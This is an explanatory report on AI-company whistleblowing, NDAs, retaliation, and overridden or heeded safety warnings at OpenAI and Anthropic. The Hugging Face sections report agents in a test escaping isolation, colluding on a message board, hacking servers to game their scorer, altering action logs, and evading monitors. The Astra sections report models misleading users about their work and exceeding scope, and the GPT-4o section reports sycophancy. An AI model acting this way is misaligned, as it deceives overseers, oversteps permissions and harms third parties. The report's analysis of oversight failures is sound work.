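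McCandlish also wrote that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. Nanda objected that his agreement had very explicitly forbidden it. McCandlish then clarified that he was not denying that Anthropic had offered confidential agreements. Anthropic released Nanda from both the non-disparagement and the secrecy clauses after he asked. Nanda wrote that he did not think the company had behaved that badly.

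Anthropic's agreement put less pressure on employees than OpenAI's, because those who refused to sign lost a bonus rather than money they had already earned. Such agreements were also common. A start-up founder in the discussion had received two template severance letters, one from an investor and one from a law firm, and both contained the same two clauses. Another former employee, who left Anthropic in 2023, said the company had never offered him such an agreement. This evidence makes it less likely that Anthropic planned to hide safety problems. But secret agreements mislead outsiders even when copied from a template, and Anthropic announced the change only after Habryka raised the matter publicly.

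### Was money the reason for silence?

In May 2024, OpenAI dropped its threat to former employees' equity, which allows a rough test of whether money had kept them quiet. If it had, many of them should have spoken out afterward.

A group on LessWrong compiled a list of former OpenAI staff and asked those who were free to criticise the company to say so. They called these statements "canaries", after the notices that some internet companies post to say that they have received no secret government demands for data. If enough people declared themselves free, the silence of the others would stand out. The group estimated that more than 500 people might have signed OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, but found only five who had publicly said they were released from it.

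Those numbers do not show that the rest were still under the agreement. Piper had spoken to many former employees and was confident that OpenAI had released nearly all of them. One had stayed quiet because OpenAI had released him from the promise not to criticise it but not from the promise to keep the agreement secret, so he asked the company for permission before mentioning either. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which supports insiders at AI companies, states the estimate more strongly in *What Happens When AI Insiders Speak Up?*, saying that the agreements had bound over 500 people. The original list counted people who might have signed.

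Another former OpenAI employee, who had moved to METR, an organisation that tests AI models, listed in the same discussion the biggest forces that discourage people from criticising AI companies:

1. Confidentiality agreements, which cover anything that a person saw inside the company.
2. The company's informal power. It can lose interest in joint research, enforce its secrecy rules more strictly, or make life harder for the critic's friends who still work there.
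3. The wish to be a neutral expert and not a campaigner.

As far as this person could remember, fear of losing money had never affected their decisions. They had not considered that OpenAI might take back the equity. Signing had probably still influenced them, because they wanted AI companies to see them as someone who keeps promises.

This is the recollection of one person, who was unusual in having pledged in 2021 to give away 80% of their OpenAI equity. People who publicly discuss their former employer are also likely to be less afraid than those who don't. Money clearly mattered when employees had a week to decide whether to sign, but it explains less well why so few spoke after the threat had gone.

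Confidentiality probably explains more, because it covers the facts that outsiders most need. OpenAI's concession in 2024 allowed a former employee to say that the safety tests in a published system card are too weak, since anyone can read the card. A former employee who revealed that the company had skipped a test would still break the confidentiality agreement that employees sign when they join. The public could therefore hear more opinions from former staff without learning many more facts.

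### Dismissal, leak tracing and subpoenas

Current employees can also lose their jobs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI fired in April 2024, says he wrote an internal memo criticising the company's security and sent it to the board after a serious security incident. By his account, OpenAI reprimanded him for going to the board and later fired him for leaking. He says the supposed leak was a planning document he had shared with outside researchers for comments, after removing anything sensitive. He also says the company told him he would have received only a warning if he had not written the memo.

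OpenAI told The New York Times in July 2024 that Aschenbrenner's concerns had not led to his departure, and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work. Each side could be partly right, because sharing the document may have broken a rule and the memo may have made managers less willing to forgive it. A company can almost always find another reason to dismiss someone who has given a warning, and a few of those reasons will be valid.

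A similar dispute arose in January 2026, when OpenAI fired a safety executive who had opposed its planned "adult mode". The company cited sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that almost nobody could prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that her former colleagues will decide for themselves why she was fired. They are campaigning for stronger laws, but the deterrent they describe does not depend on who is right about her case, because employees who cannot tell why a colleague lost her job may decide to be careful about what they say.

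Staff can avoid an open dispute by talking to journalists anonymously, but the company may still identify them. According to AIWI, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT that could search employees' Slack messages, emails and documents. By February 2026 the team was using it to compare news stories with internal material and work out who had access to the leaked information. AIWI relied on public sources and did not ask the company to confirm them.

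Such a tool becomes more effective with each leak. Suppose 40 employees could open the document behind one news story and 30 could open the document behind another, but only five could open both. If the same person leaked both, the second story reduces the suspects from 40 to five. Companies have good reasons to trace stolen trade secrets, but the same search would also find someone who had told a reporter about a skipped safety test. Employees who know about the tool may keep quiet even if it never catches anyone.

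OpenAI has also used the courts against outside critics. In 2025 it sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to non-profits that had criticised it, including Encode. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoena to Encode by saying that the group's support for Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI raised fair questions about who was funding it. Courts allow companies to ask such questions, but a small organisation has to pay lawyers to answer them. Employees who want help with a warning often turn to groups like these, and may hesitate if they think OpenAI could demand the group's correspondence.

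### What published cases show about retaliation

AIWI's 2026 review is the broadest attempt to find out what happens to people who speak up. The organisation examined more than 70 cases related to AI safety and published 22. It used news reports, congressional records, company documents and whistleblowers' own accounts. Six cases concern named people.

| Whistleblower | What happened to them | What followed |
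|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | Risked about $2 million in equity, but kept it | OpenAI dropped the non-disparagement clause |
| Frances Haugen, Facebook | Left and testified to lawmakers | Her testimony influenced EU and UK laws |
| Jack Poulson, Google | Resigned after about a month of internal questions | Google ended its censored search engine for China |
| Lukasz Krupski, Tesla | Surveillance and sanctions; won two court cases and about £10,000, but remains unemployed | His reports contributed to a recall of 2 million vehicles |
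| Shane Jones, Microsoft | Still works there | Microsoft updated some safety features of its image generator |
| Timnit Gebru, Google | Lost her job in a dispute over a research paper | Google reorganised its AI ethics work |

The other 16 cases involve insiders who spoke anonymously to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. Six concern OpenAI and five concern xAI. They include reports that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, and that xAI's chatbot Grok had produced child sexual abuse material. The counts for these two companies might be high because they treat warnings worse than other companies do, or because reporters have more sources there.

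AIWI found that all six named people first tried to raise their concerns internally, and that some change at the company followed in every case. But whistleblowers become well known partly because something changed, so a review of well-known cases will include few who achieved nothing. The changes also varied in size. Microsoft, for example, never withdrew the image generator. Most of the six cases concerned other technology, such as cars and social media, and only Kokotajlo's was about a company racing to build the most capable models.

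Five of the six no longer work at the company they criticised, but that doesn't show how often companies retaliate, because punishment affects which cases become public. Suppose that 1,000 employees raise concerns and their companies punish 50 of them. If half of the punished employees go public but only 2% of the others do, the public will hear about 25 people who were punished and 19 who were not. Retaliation would then seem to happen in more than half of cases, although the true rate was 5%. If the companies instead paid all 50 to sign secret settlements, the public would hear of no retaliation. Even an accurate rate would leave out employees who were too frightened to speak.

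### Incentives after Anthropic's listing

Employees' equity in these companies is now worth far more than it was in 2024. OpenAI was worth about $80 billion when Piper published her first report. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). At the offer price of $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.5 trillion, counting shares that staff have yet to receive.

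Most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days to sell all their shares, but employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). At the first day's closing price of just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026), an employee with 100,000 shares could have sold 10,000 of them for about $970,000. If a safety scandal then cut the price by 10%, her remaining shares would lose about $870,000. One person's warning would rarely move the price that much. But she would know that her colleagues' savings depend on the same shares, which adds to the social pressure that the former OpenAI employee at METR described.

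In other ways the listing makes it easier to speak. OpenAI could threaten to exclude former employees from tender offers because they had nowhere else to sell their shares. Once Anthropic's waiting period ends, its former employees can sell on the stock market without the company's help, and those who have sold can afford to hire lawyers and go without a salary. The listing may therefore lead to more warnings from people who have left and fewer from people still waiting for shares to vest.

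Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised on the day of the listing that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure" when deciding how fast to train and release models, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The co-founders control 50.1% of the votes, so outside shareholders cannot force them to break that promise, but a fall in the share price could still reduce an employee's savings.

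It is hard to tell how much any of this worries people from day to day. Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who had just started his own company, told Fortune (2026) that his locked-up OpenAI equity was a "huge proportion" of his net worth and that he was stressed about what would happen to it. But he suspected that most of his former colleagues didn't think much about theirs.

Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning about human extinction, gave up his equity by leaving before it vested. He had worked there for four months, and shares start to vest after six, according to Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026). If he had stayed two more months, he would have received his first shares at around the time of the listing. Kokotajlo, by contrast, had risked equity that he had already earned. Coxon said that he no longer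 had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, which counters the common suspicion that such warnings are advertising. He still owned equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, and could in theory profit from damage to a rival, but he was warning about the whole industry, so his OpenAI shares would also have lost value if investors had taken him seriously.

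## What happened to internal warnings that were overridden?

Some OpenAI employees raised concerns inside the company despite these risks. Enough is known publicly about three episodes to trace them from the warning to the decision and its result: the launch of GPT-4o in 2024, an update to that model in 2025, and the tests that led to the attack on Hugging Face in 2026. All three come from OpenAI, partly because its staff talk to reporters and partly because the company published long accounts of two of them. They cannot show whether OpenAI treats warnings worse than its rivals do.

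### A week to test GPT-4o

In the summer of 2023, OpenAI promised the White House that it would rigorously test new models for dangers such as helping people build biological weapons. GPT-4o, which would power ChatGPT, was the company's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. But according to a July 2024 Washington Post article republished by the Sun Journal, OpenAI invited staff to a launch party before testing had begun. To meet the May 2024 launch date set by the company's leaders, staff then squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks into a single week. Employees complained. "We basically failed at the process," said one of the three people who described these events, anonymously for fear of retaliation.

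A member of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, gave the Post a more favourable account, also anonymously. By his telling, the team saw the problem coming and planned for it:

- In April he told company leaders, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, that time would be tight. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.
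- A few weeks before the launch, the team began rehearsing the tests. It booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to study the results.
- The team then ran the tests within one week. He said this was long enough, though he admitted that the timing was "squeezed" and that the team agreed afterwards not to do it that way again.

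An OpenAI spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She said it had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, and would allow more time in future. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

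The party invitation, the detail people remember, is weak evidence because companies book rooms in advance and most of the staff expected the model to pass. The fallback plan matters more because it means leaders had listened to at least one warning about the schedule and agreed what to do if the results were bad. Nobody in the article claimed the tests had missed a danger.

Still, the plan protected the launch date as well as the public, because OpenAI would release some version of GPT-4o in May whatever the tests found. The plan could help only if a problem showed up within the week, and employees complained that a week might be too short to find one. OpenAI did not move the date in response. The Post did not report exactly when staff complained or to whom, but by the time testing began, customers and colleagues were already expecting a product.

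OpenAI's promise of more time does not seem to have lasted. AIWI's list of cases includes later reports from insiders, beginning in 2025, that the company had cut safety testing from months to days. A shorter test can be just as thorough if it is automated, but a few days leaves staff little time to investigate an odd result, and even less to persuade anyone to postpone a launch.

### The update that flattered its users

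In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of how the company came to release the update.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Before 24 April | Some expert testers say that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI decides to launch |
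| Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April | OpenAI releases the update to all users |
| Sunday 27 April | Staff conclude that the model is misbehaving, and change its standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its account and calls the launch "the wrong call" |

The testers were experienced staff who talk to each new model before its release to catch what automated tests miss, a practice that OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". The automated tests of this update looked good, and so did an A/B test, in which the company gives a small number of users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's. A few of the expert testers had a bad feeling about the update, but OpenAI released it because users seemed to like it.

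The A/B test that outweighed the testers' unease was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had changed how it trained the model, partly by adding a reward based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, so the new reward probably encouraged flattery and weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding it in check. The A/B test then judged the model partly by the same clicks. The extra thumbs-ups showed that the training had worked, but not that the answers were good for anyone. The testers' unease was one of the few pieces of evidence that did not depend on users' approval.

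An average can also hide serious harm to a few people. If the new version encouraged a delusion or a reckless decision in one of every 2,000 users, a trial with 10,000 users would include about five such people. Their clicks would barely affect the average even if all five complained, and someone whose beliefs the model has just endorsed is more likely to click thumbs-up. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the withdrawal, said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. At the same hypothetical rate, the new version would harm 250,000 of them.

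OpenAI could have measured the problem. Its staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and its researchers were studying related issues such as emotional reliance on the model. But nobody had turned that work into a test that a model had to pass before launch. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly dealt with malicious users, while tests for faults such as deception mainly tracked progress. The expert testers therefore raised their doubts without the solid data that some employees believe they need before speaking up. They had no number to set against the A/B results, and no rule gave their doubts weight in the launch decision.

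The testers also did not say exactly what was wrong. No one explicitly flagged sycophancy during the hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. "It feels slightly off" is a much easier warning to set aside than "it agrees with people who are having delusions". If someone had given the second warning, the same managers might have held the update back, or at least asked for another week.

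Releasing the update despite the testers' doubts was a bad decision, but it was mostly not suppression. By its own account, OpenAI weighed those doubts against other evidence and gave a relevant reason for going ahead. The decision is also easier to defend because the company could restore the old version in a day, although people who used the update over that weekend could not undo what they had done on its advice.

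It is unclear how much harm the update did. The commentary *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem* cites a Rolling Stone article about people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, and argues that the update made an existing problem much worse. It also raises the question of how often this happens, which anecdotes cannot settle. In July, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) discussed the problem after a New York Times article by Kashmir Hill about users whom the chatbot's answers had sent "spiraling". The pattern began before April, so four days of one update cannot account for every such case. The earlier cases also mean that the testers had noticed a fault that mattered well beyond that update.

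OpenAI first said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", a statement quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). Days later, in a longer account on 2 May, it disclosed for the first time that its own testers had been uneasy. The company then promised that such doubts could block a launch even when the numbers looked good.

### The emails about monitoring

The two employees who emailed OpenAI's executives about monitoring were more specific than the testers. They wrote months before the attack on Hugging Face. The executives answered that the tests had to keep to the release schedule. The employees say OpenAI added no security measures as a result, according to the New York Times article in DT Next.

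The reporters saw the messages, so the exchange is well supported. The rest of the account relies on what employees told them. Two employees said that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months and had asked about weaknesses in software the company used to manage day-to-day safety. Each time, they said, executives dismissed the questions or acted too slowly. Employees also said that the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its head of information security, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily security decisions, while the chief executive, Sam Altman, was not closely involved. The article does not say which executives answered the emails.

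Outsiders sometimes got a similar response. In July, researchers at the security company Hacktron told OpenAI that they had found a way into its systems. Stuckey wrote in a shared channel that it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company acts immediately on flaws that independent researchers report, and that it recognises that it needs to move faster on security.

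The attack happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see the most the models could do. It ran many copies of each model as agents, which are programs that pursue a task over many steps without a person directing them. OpenAI meant to isolate each agent from the others and from the internet, but agents found a way to leave each other messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face.

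METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents joined an improvised message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there between 8 and 13 July. Around 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Many had unintentionally been given impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the program that scored their work. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They believed the program would check whether they had solved the task in the intended way, but METR understood that OpenAI's version contained no such check.

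In its technical report, OpenAI said agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI said its customers' data was not affected.

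METR's account is more independent than OpenAI's, but it has limits. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. OpenAI chose the period they could examine and could remove non-public information from what they published. They took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models. They had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and these were often unreliable. They also did not examine OpenAI's own investigation or the earlier incidents in training. Their findings therefore contain a great deal about the behaviour of the agents under investigation but almost nothing about how managers handled their employees' warnings.

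### Would better monitoring have prevented the attack?

OpenAI's own evidence suggests that wider monitoring might have given it earlier warning of the attack on Hugging Face. Before the attack, the company already used chain-of-thought monitors, automated systems that read the reasoning a model writes out as it works and flag anything suspicious. They covered many of its training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI said in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the monitors it was using by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face.

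The claim is plausible because the agents were open in their reasoning. One noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized" but carried on. Agents did look for ways to alter the records of their actions, and METR found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. But OpenAI said that none of the attempts it had seen changed the records its monitors read.

It is uncertain whether the monitoring employees asked for would have stopped the attack. OpenAI was describing the monitors it had after the attack, which may have been better than anything it could have switched on in the spring. The emails, as reported, asked for appropriate monitoring without naming a system, so the employees may have wanted something different. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI's staff had several chances to act before anyone connected the agents to Hugging Face.

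| Date in 2026 | What people at OpenAI noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance of this did not reach the leaders who handled the July incident |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which staff traced to a test and to agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
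| 5 July | An alert led staff to signs that someone had taken control of an internal software service | They took the service offline, closed the holes they knew about and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of credentials | They began stopping tests, and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

The June alert came two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, between 11 and 13 July. It went to the right kind of people, who found the message board but did not realise what it meant that agents were cooperating against the rules. On 5 July staff took the problem more seriously, but they repaired the service as they would after an ordinary break-in and then restarted tests of models that had already learned to misuse it. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI similarly admits that it at first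 understood the attack mainly as a security issue and only later as a problem with how its models behaved.

Better monitoring would therefore have improved the odds of preventing the attack, but not guaranteed it. If the monitors had a 90% chance of flagging the attack in time, and staff had a 50% chance of stopping the test once alerted, the chance of preventing the attack would have been 45%. Both figures are guesses, but the second should not be much higher given what happened in June. An alert that quoted the agents' own words might have been more persuasive than one about odd network traffic, because responders would have seen what the agents intended. OpenAI now expects staff to pause a test if they cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

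OpenAI found after the attack that its models were more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure during these tests when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Staff could not simply have left these restraints on, because the tests were meant to show what the models could do without them. That makes monitoring during the tests more important, which was the employees' point.

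The release schedule that the executives cited is also a poor explanation for this attack. GPT-5.6 Sol was involved, but the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. A release date may explain a general habit of hurrying, but it cannot have been the reason for testing the prototype without monitors.

OpenAI has conceded part of the criticism. Its August post said that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", a stronger admission than the "could have" in the technical report it published the same day. Altman has since called the episode a complete mistake, according to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026). He was responding to a lawsuit in which California's attorney general accuses OpenAI of testing a dangerous product without adequate supervision and then hiding information from the public. Altman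 rejects that description, arguing that some risks emerge only in real-world use, so a company has to release its models gradually to make them safe. This is a reasonable argument for gradual releases, but the agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test that was supposed to have no contact with the real world.

Altman also said that the company had moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work. An NDTV article on years of internal security complaints, also carried by The Indian Express, dates the move to August. The engineers were evidently available once the company decided that security was urgent. Some of the employees who had complained came to think that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

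In October, Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI had fired members of its safety team who were involved in investigating the attack. Three former employees published a letter responding to allegations about their dismissal, and OpenAI answered with an internal memo and a public statement. Their role in the investigation does not prove that they were fired because of it.

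### Where each warning was lost

In all three episodes somebody noticed a problem and spoke about it. The warnings failed at different points after that.

| Warning | Where it failed |
|---|---|
| Complaints about the week of tests, 2024 | Timing: leaders had already fixed the launch date |
| Testers' doubts about the update, 2025 | Wording: nobody named the fault or said how serious it was |
| Emails about monitoring, 2026 | After all five steps: executives replied with the schedule |
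| Late-May observation, 2026 | Reaching: leaders handling the July incident did not know what it meant |
| Alert of 27 June 2026 | Wording: on-call staff saw the message board but not the danger |

The emails are the most troubling case because, by the available accounts, the two employees did everything right. They noticed the gap, described it plainly and wrote to top executives months before the test. The five steps bring a warning to someone who can act on it, but they do not require that person to respond.

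The complaints of 2024 and the emails of 2026 also shared a weakness. Both warned that the company was not looking hard enough, and employees who give that warning can rarely point to the danger itself. Staff who had only a week for the tests could not list what a longer test would have found, and the two employees could not describe behaviour that nobody was monitoring. An executive who asks for proof of harm before paying for more tests or monitors will therefore reject most such warnings, including the correct ones. The length of the delay, by contrast, is known, and the sales team can estimate its cost.

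## When has a warning stopped or delayed a release?

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. The model had done worse than its predecessor in safety tests. Earlier in the year, the company had shelved a ChatGPT feature that some of its staff opposed, and over the summer both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their riskier work. Warnings can therefore stop or delay a company's plans, but outsiders can trace few of these decisions to a particular person's warning.

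### GPT-6.1 Astra

The new model was better in several ways than GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, it wrote better, handled complex jobs on its own and was less likely to stop before finishing a task, which OpenAI calls "model laziness". But it sometimes misled users about what it had done and used outside tools when that could be risky. It also carried on with tasks without checking with the user.

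The improvement and the faults may both come from the model's greater persistence. Suppose a user asks a model to update a website, and the model finds it doesn't have the server password. A less persistent model would give up, but a more persistent one might look for the password in someone else's files, use it, and report only that the website is up to date. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that it was hard to keep a model within its permitted scope while still letting it push through obstacles, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*.

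Jain said GPT-6.1 scored worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations. The Journal did not name them, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, so readers cannot judge how far the model fell short.

It is also unclear who argued against the release and who made the decision. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, quotes Jain on the reasons but names nobody in either role. Digital Trends says OpenAI's own researchers spotted the behaviour. Someone presumably had to argue that two bad results outweighed the model's better writing and greater persistence, but no individual's warning is on record. The only explanation for the decision comes from OpenAI.

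OpenAI had reasons besides the test results to be careful. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and Florida's attorney general had been suing the company since June. A week earlier, OpenAI had halted training of its most powerful models after an agent got around its internet restrictions. OpenAI says the GPT-6.1 decision was separate, but a model that exceeded its instructions would have been unusually hard to defend that week. The company also had a reason to go ahead with the launch, because its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products, was a day away.

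The delay was short. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). GPT-6.1 had been due in October, so customers waited about two and a half to seven weeks longer for an upgrade, and could use GPT-6 Astra in the meantime.

Jain had criticised GPT-6.1 partly for how it reported its work, and its successor, GPT-6.2, had a related fault. OpenAI wrote in its system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that GPT-6.2 was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. The fault may have been milder in GPT-6.2, and this time OpenAI disclosed it and strengthened its monitoring. But the company did not delay the release until GPT-6.2 was as honest as GPT-6 Astra in this respect.

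### ChatGPT's "adult mode"

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that verified adults would be able to use ChatGPT for erotica. Thubron writes in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* that the feature was due in the first quarter of 2026. Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed it. Sayidali and colleagues write that she had also raised concerns about child safety in the weeks before she lost her job.

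OpenAI fired her in early January after a leave of absence, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false" in a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*. OpenAI denied that the concerns she had raised played any part.

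The feature did not last much longer than she did. In March OpenAI postponed it, then put it on hold indefinitely. Several explanations have appeared:

- A spokesperson first said that OpenAI wanted to focus on work that mattered to more users, such as improving ChatGPT's intelligence and personality (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT*).
- OpenAI later told the Financial Times that it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding (Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026)).
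- The Financial Times reported that staff were worried about unhealthy attachment and about minors seeing sexual content, while investors thought the feature carried too much risk for a small commercial benefit.
- OpenAI was also cutting products it regarded as "side quests" to concentrate on business customers, and had closed its video app, Sora, less than a week before.

These reasons are compatible, so it is hard to say how much the staff's objections contributed. The objections were probably not enough on their own, since Beiermeister had objected by January at the latest and OpenAI gave up the launch only in March, by which time investors had doubts and the company was looking for things to cut. The objections may still have contributed by giving investors specific reasons to worry.

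OpenAI could have turned one of the objections into a test by agreeing on an acceptable error rate for identifying adults before the launch. An employee worried about children could then have cited that rate. In January, OpenAI began introducing a system worldwide that predicts ChatGPT users' ages. Adults complained that it mistook them for teenagers, but for adult mode, mistaking teenagers for adults matters more. If, to use invented numbers, 10 million teenagers used ChatGPT and the system mistook 5% of them for adults, 500,000 minors could have opened the feature. A stricter system would let in fewer minors but lock out more adults.

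In September 2026 OpenAI still had no launch date for the feature, and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). The company has not renounced the idea, and when it first postponed the feature, it said it still believed in "treating adults like adults". Colleagues who share Beiermeister's concerns saw OpenAI fire her before it shelved the feature she had opposed.

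### Pauses and restricted releases

OpenAI had delayed a model for safety reasons at least once before. In July 2025, a week before the planned launch, Altman postponed the company's open-weight model, which anyone would be able to download. He wrote that OpenAI needed more time to test it and that "once weights are out, they can’t be pulled back", according to The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety*. He did not mention a bad test result or credit anyone with a warning, and his post is the only account of the reasons.

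The pauses of summer 2026 were larger. OpenAI stopped some of its most advanced training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It did so to improve isolation, monitoring and the training that keeps models within their instructions. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on 28 August.

Meanwhile OpenAI had tested GPT-6 Astra for its ability to break into computer systems. On 7 August the company said it "cannot rule out" that the model had reached the Critical level, the highest in its safety framework. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Some work stopped because OpenAI could not show that Astra was below the threshold, without anyone having to prove that it was dangerous. The employees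 who had emailed about monitoring had faced the opposite burden of proof.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026)), but planned to give only a handful of partners access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. The restriction had a financial cost because, according to Fortune (2026), the company regards selling AI for cyber defence as a critical source of revenue.

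Anthropic also restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, before the summer's incidents became public. In a post on 31 August, it said it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Anthropic's own statements are the main source for these decisions, so it is hard to tell whether a particular employee's warning led to either. In mid-August, the company was still insisting that its safety measures were good enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

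### How these cases differ from the overridden warnings

The table compares OpenAI's decisions, since more is known about them. The first three rows are the overridden warnings from 2024 to 2026.

| Decision | Basis of the concern | Had there been a public incident? | Cost of acting | Were outsiders watching? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launched GPT-4o after a week of tests | Judgement that a week was too short | No | Missing a fixed launch date | Hardly |
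| Released the flattering GPT-4o update | Testers' unease, against good test results | No | Holding back an update that users liked | Hardly |
| Tested models without the monitoring staff wanted | Judgement that monitoring was inadequate | No | Slower tests and releases | Hardly |
| Delayed the open-weight model | Judgement that it needed more tests | No | Missing a launch planned for the next week | Developers waiting for it |
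| Shelved adult mode | Judgement of staff and investors | Yes, including a scandal over sexual images made with xAI's Grok | Low | Investors and courts |
| Paused Astra training and other work | The attack and cyber tests | Yes | Two weeks, and longer for the largest runs | Press and rivals |
| Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Two safety evaluations | Yes | About two and a half to seven weeks | Senate, Florida and the press |

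Whether a company delays after a warning depends less on the cost of the delay than one might expect. OpenAI released the flattering update even though holding it back for a week would have cost little. In 2026, it paused some of its most valuable training for two weeks while competing with Anthropic and preparing to go public.

The two groups differ more clearly in whether a public incident came first. Three of the four decisions to hold back followed one, while none of the overridden warnings did. The monitoring emails give the clearest comparison. Before the attack, executives put the release schedule first, but afterwards OpenAI interrupted training, partly to expand its monitoring. The situations differed because the employees had been worried about tests, not training, but the interruption showed that the company could tolerate a pause.

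No one can separate the effect of the attack from the effect of the scrutiny that followed. The Astra pauses and the GPT-6.1 decision came within about three months of each other at the same company, so they are hardly independent evidence. The delay to the open-weight model and Anthropic's restriction of Mythos Preview show that a company can act before a public disaster. Releasing the open-weight model would have been irreversible, and the chief executive himself argued for waiting and, as far as outsiders know, did not need to be persuaded.

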